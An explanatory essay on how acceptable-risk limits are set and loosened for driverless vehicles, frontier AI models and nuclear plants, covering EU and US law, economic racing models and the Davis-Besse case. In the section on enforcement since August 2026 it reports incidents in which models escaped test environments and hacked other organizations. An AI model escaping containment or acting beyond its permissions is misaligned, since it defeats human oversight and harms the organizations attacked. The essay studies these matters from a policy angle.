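*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. Its binding text requires vehicles to be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning more overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the record of careful human drivers and the state of the art.

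The number appears in a footnote, which cites EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars and suggests that one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) "could be considered" as an indicative criterion for putting such vehicles on the market. The figure is not binding, because manufacturers may use other metrics if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. But they must convince a national approval authority, which can run its own tests before the vehicle goes on sale. Neither the EU nor the US requires such approval for a general-purpose AI model.

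Suppose a company runs 1,500 driverless vehicles for ten hours a day, for a total of about 5.5 million hours a year. If the vehicles only just meet the criterion, they will kill about one person every two years. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 30 million hours without a death, or five and a half years of driving, to show with 95% confidence that it complies. A fleet of 150,000 could drive those hours in 20 days, but if it only just met the criterion, it would kill about three people in that time and 55 in a year. Manufacturers therefore have to rely largely on simulations and less serious collisions for evidence.

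The UK chose a verbal standard that may be stricter. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The average driver is a weaker benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or reckless. If, for example, such people did 10% of the driving and caused 60% of the deaths, the other drivers would cause 40% of the deaths in 90% of the driving. Their death rate would be about 44% of the average (0.4 ÷ 0.9), so a car that only matched the average would be more than twice as dangerous as a careful driver.

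The US has no equivalent federal standard for how safely a car must drive itself. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal equipment rules, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the business in December 2024 after spending about $10 billion. A regulator can therefore enforce a safety standard, at great cost to a company, without setting a numerical limit on risk.

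### Caps on the number of vehicles

A limit per hour allows more deaths as a fleet grows, so a cap on the number of vehicles can matter as much as the limit itself. The EU's scheme for driverless vehicles allowed at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted this cap for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The European Commission said it did this because the technology was ready for large-scale use and new international rules on steering and braking had made full approval possible.

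The same regulation tightened the safety requirements for these cars. Under the general rules, a vehicle that cannot avoid a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle must slow down by at least 20 km/h before impact. A self-parking car must avoid all collisions with people or objects in its path, and may not exceed 30 km/h. The Commission kept the cap for other driverless vehicles. It seems to have been responding to evidence more than giving way to pressure, although manufacturers clearly benefit.

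US federal equipment rules assume a human driver, so a vehicle without mirrors or a steering wheel may need an exemption. The law capped exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. In 2017, the House of Representatives voted to raise the cap in stages to 100,000, but the Senate did not pass the bill. In 2025, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, promised to decide on applications within months instead of years and reduced some crash reporting requirements. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy justified the wider programme of changes by saying that the US was in a race with China.

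Exempting driverless vehicles from mirror requirements is hard to object to. Reducing crash reports is more worrying, because a regulator without a numerical limit relies on them to learn that a vehicle is dangerous.

### The Seoul commitments and the EU AI Act

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. As Koessler and colleagues note, companies could define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the circumstances of deployment. Most chose capabilities. The commitments were voluntary, and nobody could enforce them.

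The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't set an acceptable probability or severity of harm. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and the company that provides the system initially makes that judgment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public.

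A voluntary code explains how these developers can comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require a developer that signs it to take these steps:

1. Write a safety framework that describes and justifies its criteria for acceptable risk. The developer must finalize it at least two weeks before release and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.
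2. Identify the model's systemic risks. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
3. Test the model, work out how each harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity.
4. Compare each risk, and the overall risk, with the criteria, allowing a safety margin for errors such as weak tests or safeguards that attackers get around.
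5. If any risk is unacceptable, add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then repeat the assessment.
6. Send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to go ahead and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
7. Monitor the model after release and review the framework at least once a year.

The code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. For the four risks that every developer must consider, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities but need not include a probability. The estimate in step 3 can be a phrase such as "unlikely", and the safety margin need only be "appropriate".

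Two developers could each estimate a 0.8% chance of some disaster and double it as a safety margin, which gives 1.6%. If the first has set its limit at 1% and the second at 2%, the first must stop but the second can go ahead. Both could comply with the code if they justified their limits. The AI Office could reject the second developer's justification, but it would have no official figure to cite.

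A developer can also loosen its criteria later, but it must record how and why it changed the framework and send the new version to the AI Office. The public may see less detail than the AI Office does. For example, xAI's public framework uses the code's terms "risk tiers" and "safety margins" vaguely, but the company may have told the AI Office more.

Under one exemption in the code, a developer need not protect its model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense for a single model, because a thief would gain little. However, if one company publishes the weights of a very dangerous model, the exemption releases developers of all weaker models from the code's security requirements, even for models once considered dangerous enough to protect.

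The drafters loosened the code before it took effect. The third draft, in March 2025, removed key performance indicators and gave developers more freedom in how they met its aims. Even so, Meta refused to sign. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but have to demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

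### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission usually starts by asking for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these requests are legally binding and that a company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the answer is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also order the developer to correct a problem and, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, restrict access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

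The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 29, including some to developers of the most advanced models about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In October, the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January.

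The Act exempts research, so these cases may show how far the law applies before release. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. If they are right, a developer could run a model internally at a risk level unacceptable for release, and the Commission could do little until the model was on the market.

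The Commission also has limited staff and faces political pressure. Its model evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though 60 independent experts also advise the AI Office. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably influence how the rules are enforced for years. Four months into enforcement, the Commission had not fined any developer under the rules for general-purpose models.

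### California and New York

American states came closer to a general ban on releasing dangerous models, and then abandoned it.

| Bill | Size of the catastrophe | Rule on release | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | No release if there is an "unreasonable risk" of such harm | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations |
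| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No release if there is an "unreasonable risk" of such harm | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The developer follows its own published framework | $1 million per violation |
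| RAISE Act, as later amended | Same as SB 53 | The developer follows its own published framework | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

None of the four versions sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe, though all define how much harm counts as one. SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of a catastrophe but does not specify how likely a risk must be to be material.

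"Unreasonable risk" would still have been a real limit. American courts often decide whether a risk was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected saving is

(0.002 − 0.001) × $1 billion = $1 million

Under this test, a developer would act unreasonably if it refused to spend $600,000 on the safeguard, but it could refuse to spend $2 million. The acceptable probability therefore depends on what safeguards cost, and a developer might not learn whether a court agreed with its judgment until after a disaster. That uncertainty was one of the main complaints about SB 1047.

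OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. After winning several amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

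Newsom's stated objection doesn't fully explain why he signed SB 53 a year later. That law also covers only the largest models, and it mostly applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The main difference was that SB 53 had no ban on release. A more charitable explanation is that the expert group he set up after the veto had recommended starting with transparency because the evidence about risks was still developing. Both the lobbying and the experts' advice pointed towards a weaker law, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

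California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the state can fine the developer for breaking its own rules. The developer can change those rules if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic or OpenAI promised to keep the annual risk of a catastrophe below 0.1%, California could hold it to that promise. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to use only "appropriate" safeguards, so the law gives companies a reason to make vague promises.

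New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to replace most of it with text modelled on California's SB 53. She said she wanted a common standard with California. Technology companies had lobbied against the original version. A month before she signed, the political group Leading the Future chose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target in a congressional race. The group had more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. The companies got much of what they wanted, though the timing doesn't prove that pressure changed the bill.

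### Postponing the EU's high-risk rules

The EU AI Act requires that the risk remaining in high-risk AI systems be "acceptable". This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

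The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. Many governments were also late in setting up enforcement. By March 2026, only eight member states had reported a contact point for enforcement, according to a European Parliament briefing, although the deadline had been August 2025.

Companies had pushed for a longer delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. A spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed its delay four months later.

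The companies had also wanted to postpone the rules for general-purpose models, but those took effect on time, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on the original date. The Omnibus also added a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Commercial pressure probably contributed to the delay, but it succeeded only where the Commission also had a practical reason to wait.

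### Federal moves against state laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives voted to block states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had asked the federal government for relief from state rules two months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban as too blunt. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. He argued in the order that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so only a court or Congress could override SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

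A single federal law could set a stricter limit than any state has, and would spare companies from following several versions of the same rule. But the ten-year ban would have removed the states' limits before Congress had agreed on one of its own.

### How good are the reasons for relaxing the rules?

Waiting for standards is reasonable when a company can't tell what the law requires. Suppose assessing a high-risk system costs €100,000. That is 10% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €1 million, but only 0.001% for one with sales of €10 billion. Without standards, the small firm may also pay for the wrong assessment and have to repeat it. A strict rule can therefore drive small firms out of the market and leave more of it to the largest companies.

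This argument applies to the EU's high-risk rules, because small firms make many of the systems those rules cover. It is much weaker against SB 1047, which covered new models only if they cost more than $100 million to train. Opponents replied that the bill would still hurt small firms, because a company such as Meta might stop publishing models that those firms could download and adapt.

Delaying approval can also lead to deaths. If human drivers kill 100 people a year on some roads and driverless cars would kill 70, a regulator that waits a year for more evidence allows 30 avoidable deaths. But if driverless cars would kill 130, approving them early causes 30 extra deaths a year. Capping their share of the driving is a sensible compromise. If that share were 1%, the same mistake would cause about 0.3 extra deaths a year, and the regulator could learn from the cars' record before allowing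 more.

Lawmakers can't use the same approach for the harms that SB 1047 covered. If a developer releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, even to a small group, the danger may become clear only when somebody uses such a weapon, and the developer can't recall the model's weights once it has published them. The argument for waiting for better evidence therefore supports relaxing limits on driverless cars more strongly than it supports dropping a ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

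## Why would a developer loosen a limit that has become expensive?

Most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people, so a developer can profit, on average, from taking a risk far higher than the public would accept. A limit set in advance is supposed to prevent this, but the developer is more tempted to loosen it as the release becomes more valuable and rivals get closer.

### The developer's break-even probability

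Suppose a model carries a risk of disaster that the developer could remove by waiting. Let G be what the developer gains by releasing now instead, H the total harm from a disaster, and s the share of that harm the developer would bear. Releasing now pays off on average if G exceeds the expected loss, p × s × H, so the break-even probability is

p* = G ÷ (s × H)

If a month's delay costs the developer $2 billion, and it would bear 1% of a $1 trillion harm, then

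p* = $2 billion ÷ (0.01 × $1 trillion) = 20%

Suppose society as a whole, including the developer, gains $4 billion from the earlier release. Society bears all of the harm, so its break-even probability is $4 billion ÷ $1 trillion, or 0.4%. At any risk between 0.4% and 20%, the developer gains on average while society loses. At 5%, for example, the developer gains an average of $1.5 billion and society loses an average of $46 billion.

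The gap widens for larger disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the harm were $10 trillion and the company could still lose only $10 billion, the company's break-even probability would stay at 20% while society's would fall to 0.04%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this kind of mismatch as a market failure, and adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

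The formula assumes that the company cares only about money. If its executives weighted other people's gains and losses a tenth as heavily as the company's own, the break-even probability in the first example would fall from 20% to about 2%, which is still five times society's figure.

### A promise that was cheap to make

The same formula shows why a developer might sincerely promise to keep a limit and later want to abandon it. Suppose that in 2023 a month's delay would have cost the developer $20 million. Its break-even probability was then 0.2%, so it would have waited at any higher risk even without a promise. Promising to stay below 1% therefore cost it nothing and may have won the trust of staff, customers and regulators. By 2026 a month's delay costs $2 billion, which raises the break-even probability to 20%. At any risk between 1% and 20%, the promise now requires the developer to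 act against its own interest, even if its values and its understanding of the risk have not changed.

Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who made the idea famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), gave the example of a government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never build flood defences there, but if people build houses anyway, it will want to protect those houses. People who foresee this will ignore the announcement.

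The limit tends to restrict AI developers when their models are most valuable, because dangerous abilities are often commercially useful. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, for example, is probably also an excellent programmer.

The developer also can't know in advance how long a delay the promise will require. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a proposal to cap the existential risk from each company at about 1% per month without delaying development by more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. In Gan's scenario, the final model would carry 57 times the permitted risk without further safety research. If the company put all its computing power into that research, it could halve the risk every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with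 the extra year the company has 30. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it turned out to be half as productive as in this scenario, the company would need more than 34 months and would have to exceed either the cap or the deadline.

A promise can also become harder to keep the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that all sides observe while computing power keeps growing. The time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years, so a side that cheated would be rewarded sooner.

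### What rivals add

Competition makes delay more expensive, because customers who leave during a month of extra testing may not come back. It can also make developers careless even when they would bear the full consequences of a disaster, as *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed with a simple model.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams.

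Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's success. The cut also costs it ε ÷ n, because it would have won one time in n anyway and its AI is now less safe. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

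Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know more. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the 60% to 20%. More information makes the race more dangerous in this model, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. However, the model is very simple. Each team chooses once, only one team can win, and no team can slow down in response to a rival's actions.

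Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also considers the uneven sharing of harm. In its model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. For a racing lab to accept a month's delay, the delay would have to reduce the accumulated risk by 33 times as much as it would for three labs acting together. Most of this difference comes from the prize.

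In this scenario, racing leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a rule common to all three labs would reduce it to 6%. If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow down partly and the chance falls to 57%. That lab would give up much of its chance at the prize for about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose the strength of the competition to reproduce an assumed racing speed. If the starting chance is 25% instead, the factor of 33 falls to about seven.

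A race is not inevitable, though. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not, because each firm wants to protect its own future profits. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are equilibria.

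Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases the danger, but unlike theirs, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they see. AI companies behave more like this, since they release several models a year and watch each other closely.

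Distrust can also keep firms racing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be the type that never stops racing. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes, even though two rational firms would have preferred to stop together. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. If they meant it, their companies have more of a coordination problem than a conflict of interests. But they risked little by saying so, because nobody expected every competitor to pause.

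Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where unsafe moves were faster and paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players behaved about equally unsafely at 60% and 90%. Their choices depended more on the opponent. The odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one, and players who were behind tended to take more risks. These patterns need replication because the researchers found them in exploratory analysis after their planned tests had failed, and they may not hold for people running companies.

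### The marginal-risk argument

Developers rarely say that they want to lower safeguards to keep up with competitors. In its October 2025 review, GovAI found no safety framework that gave this reason explicitly. Anthropic and OpenAI instead argued from marginal risk. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rival has released a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, or soon will.
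2. Anyone who wants to cause harm can use the rival's model.
3. Strict safeguards on our own model would therefore prevent little harm.
4. Those safeguards cost time and money.
5. We should therefore be free to lower them.

The first premise is hard to check. Companies keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate what their models can do. They can struggle to assess even their own models. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them.

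The second premise holds only if attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. The third premise also requires that using both models together gives attackers no extra help. GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable. It considers the last unlikely to hold because models with different strengths can complement each other.

The third premise fails more clearly for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second careless chatbot exposes more people to such advice. Similarly, a second model that could escape human control adds to the risk from the first.

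A better version of the argument concerns who leads the industry. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* objects that people who build advanced AI justify it by saying that their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome, not that it adds little risk. On this view, if a careful developer pauses, careless ones take the lead. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its pause commitment.

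The argument can be right. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% if the careful developer builds the most powerful system first and 20% if a careless rival does. If the careful developer keeps going, each has an even chance of being first, and the overall risk is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%

If the developer pauses, the rival is certain to be first and the risk is 20%, so pausing to keep to a 1% limit would make the world more dangerous. But staying in the race may make the rival hurry. If the closer race raised the developer's risk to 15% and the rival's to 30%, with each equally likely to be first, the overall risk would be 22.5%, and pausing would be safer. The argument therefore depends on how rivals respond, which a developer can only guess, and on whether the developer is more careful, which most developers presumably believe about themselves.

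The argument can also be repeated indefinitely. Suppose the riskiest developer poses a 1% risk, and five others may each exceed the riskiest rival by one percentage point because the addition seems negligible. The first goes to 2%, the second to 3%, and the fifth reaches 6%. The original developer can then use the same rule to go to 7%. A stricter rule, under which nobody may exceed the riskiest rival, would stop the increase but still let the least careful company set the standard. Koessler and colleagues point out that the problem gets worse if developers count the risk they expect from competitors, because each could then behave recklessly on the assumption that the others will.

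The marginal-risk argument is strongest when the risk is misuse and anyone can already download an equally capable, well-known model. Refusing to answer a question protects almost nobody if that model answers it easily. The argument is much weaker when the rival's model is expected but not yet released, when the rival could still withdraw it, or when the harm grows with the number of users or models.

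### What pushes the other way

Developers also have selfish reasons to keep a limit. In the break-even formula, these either increase the developer's share of the harm or reduce its gain from an early release. If stricter liability raised the developer's share from 1% to 5%, its break-even probability would fall from 20% to 4%. If breaking a public promise would also cost it $1.5 billion in lost business, its gain would shrink to $0.5 billion and the break-even probability to 1%, leaving it no financial reason to exceed a 1% limit.

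Loosening a limit could increase a developer's liability. GovAI notes that a company which recognized a risk, added safeguards and later weakened them would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The company may also not escape liability by arguing that its competitors would have caused the harm anyway. GovAI compares this to the case of a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that precautions at that mine alone would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all the owners liable. But liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company cannot pay damages.

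Customers may pay more for a model from a company they trust, particularly if a failure would hurt them directly. They have less reason to care about a risk to strangers, and they may leave if safeguards block harmless requests. Skilled researchers are scarce, and some would quit a company that broke its word, but employees who own shares also profit from an early release. Reputation can matter a great deal after a visible accident, as it did for Cruise, but it does little to protect a limit if outsiders can't tell when the company exceeds it.

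### Six ways a limit gives way

A developer under pressure can abandon its limit without saying so. Suppose its limit is a 1% chance per year that its model helps someone kill at least 50 people, and the estimate for a new model is 3%.

| What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Raises the number | The limit becomes 5%. |
| Lowers the estimate | Analysts assume less skilled attackers, and the estimate falls to 0.9%. |
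| Narrows the harms covered | The limit now applies only to attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, which have an estimated probability of 0.5%. |
| Switches from absolute to marginal risk | A rival's model already poses a 2.5% risk, so the new model counts as adding 0.5 points. |
| Grants an exception | The limit stays at 1%, but the chief executive approves this release anyway. |
| Postpones the test | The developer releases the model as a preview and estimates the risk later. |

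Only the first of these changes the published figure. Lowering the estimate is probably the hardest to detect, because each judgment behind it can look reasonable.

Experts tend to agree that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement about conflicts of interest scored 1.54, the second-highest of all. The statement that companies alone should set the thresholds scored lowest, at −1.43. The survey measured opinion, so it does not show how often conflicts of interest actually influence thresholds.

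### Telling honest revision from giving way

Some changes are justified, since a developer that kept a limit after learning it rested on a mistake would be stubborn rather than safe. To judge a change, an outsider can start by asking what the new evidence is about.

Evidence that a model is less dangerous than expected should lower the estimate of its risk, but it is no reason to raise the limit, which sets how much risk is acceptable. If better tests lowered the estimate from 3% to 0.5%, the model would meet a 1% limit without any change to the limit. A capability threshold, however, is only a proxy for risk, so raising it would be reasonable if studies showed that the capability helped attackers less than assumed.

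A developer that learns a rival has released a model, or that a delay would cost more than expected, has mainly learned how much it would cost to keep the limit. The news can be relevant to marginal risk under the conditions above, but it does not make the developer's own model any safer.

The timing of a revision is also evidence of why a developer made it, though weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a company that revises its limits honestly has a 5% chance of doing so in the month before a release that would breach them, and a company that gives in to pressure has an 80% chance. If both kinds of company are equally common, there is a 94% chance that a company revising its limits in that month gave in. But developers do much of their testing just before release, so honest revisions may also be more common then. If the honest company's chance were 40%, the probability that the company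 gave in would fall to 67%.

A series of changes is better evidence of commercial pressure than a single change. If honest revisions were equally likely to tighten or loosen a limit, five independent revisions would all loosen it only about 3% of the time. A developer could reply that it had deliberately started with very cautious limits, so most revisions were bound to loosen them. That reply is much more convincing if the developer said so at the start and described what evidence would change its mind.

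A company that wants to release a model may search harder for reasons to relax a limit than for reasons to tighten it, and still find a good one. Outsiders can rarely prove why a company changed a limit, but if it publishes its evidence, they can check whether someone with nothing to gain from the release would reach the same conclusion.

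## What happened to such limits in other industries when they became expensive?

When limits on risk became expensive in nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation, the people in charge often kept the limits but found a way to treat risky decisions as acceptable under them. Investigators who could demand records and question staff have documented several cases in detail, but they have had more trouble establishing that money was the reason.

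### The Davis-Besse nuclear plant

In early 2001, the operators of the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found serious cracks in nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the pressure inside could blow it out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. In August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. Each reactor had to shut down for its inspection.

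By November, ten of the 12 had inspected or agreed to do so by the deadline, and the NRC gave an eleventh until January 19. Only FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse in Ohio, held out. It wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March. The company told officials that an extra shutdown would be costly and might affect the region's winter electricity supply, according to *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (NRC Inspector General, 2002).

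All six other reactors of the same make had cracked nozzles, and NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. On November 21, the draft went to the agency's commissioners. Six days later, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked what the company could do to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on February 16, the earliest date it could get new fuel. It also offered to run the reactor slightly cooler until then and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling.

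The staff voted on this offer the next day, and three people still wanted to issue the order. The manager running the meeting then asked them the narrower question of whether a nozzle was likely to fail before February 16. Everyone agreed that it was not, and the NRC dropped the order.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the risk estimate behind the decision. As GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains, the NRC put the chance that a nozzle would fail at one in 50 per year, and the chance that the resulting leak would damage the reactor core at one in 370:

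1/50 × 1/370 ≈ 1 in 18,500 per year

The NRC had no guidelines specifically for shutting a plant down, so staff used the ones for licence changes. Under these, the agency generally refuses any change that raises the frequency of core damage by one in 100,000 per year or more. The estimated increase was more than five times that amount.

The NRC (2004) replied that the plant was within the guidelines because it would run for only about seven more weeks. The agency had averaged the risk from those weeks over a whole year, counting the risk for the rest of the year as zero.

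| Way of expressing the added risk | NRC's estimate | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Rate while the plant runs | 1 in 18,500 per year | Generally refuse at 1 in 100,000 per year or more |
| Total over seven weeks | 1 in 200,000 | Unacceptable above 1 in 2 million |
| Seven weeks' risk averaged over a year | 1 in 200,000 per year | May approve, after more analysis, between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year |

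The guideline in the second row was for relaxing a plant's operating rules. GAO conceded that it did not directly apply, but an NRC official had cited it.

Seven weeks at a given level of risk does add up to less than a year at that level, as the NRC said, but a regulator that compares a seven-week total with an annual limit can approve almost any danger that is short enough. GAO's consultants compared this to a driver who goes 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage the rest of the time, and claims an average speed of 10 miles per hour. Averaged over ten years, the same seven weeks would add a risk of only one in two million per year, low enough for the NRC to approve without further analysis.

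GAO found no sign of the averaging in the agency's records before February 2004. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, quotes an NRC status report from November 30, 2001, in which the staff acknowledged that the risk could be above "normally accepted guidelines" but did not consider it undue. If the quotation is accurate, the staff knew at the time that they might be making an exception.

The estimate was also too low because the NRC had left out corrosion. The cooling water contained boric acid, which can corrode a reactor's steel lid if it leaks. The NRC had not worked out how uncertain the estimate was, and GAO's consultants thought the uncertainty was probably large enough to make the estimate of questionable value.

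### Did FirstEnergy's finances decide it?

The Inspector General concluded that NRC staff had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC had a goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on companies, and the director responsible for reactors told investigators that staff should consider the "business case" as long as a plant remained safe.

The agency's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), called this finding incorrect in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replying for all the commissioners. He argued that the NRC considers costs only after it is satisfied about safety, and that the staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern. GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute the NRC's position. The agency did not write down its reasons for the decision until a year later.

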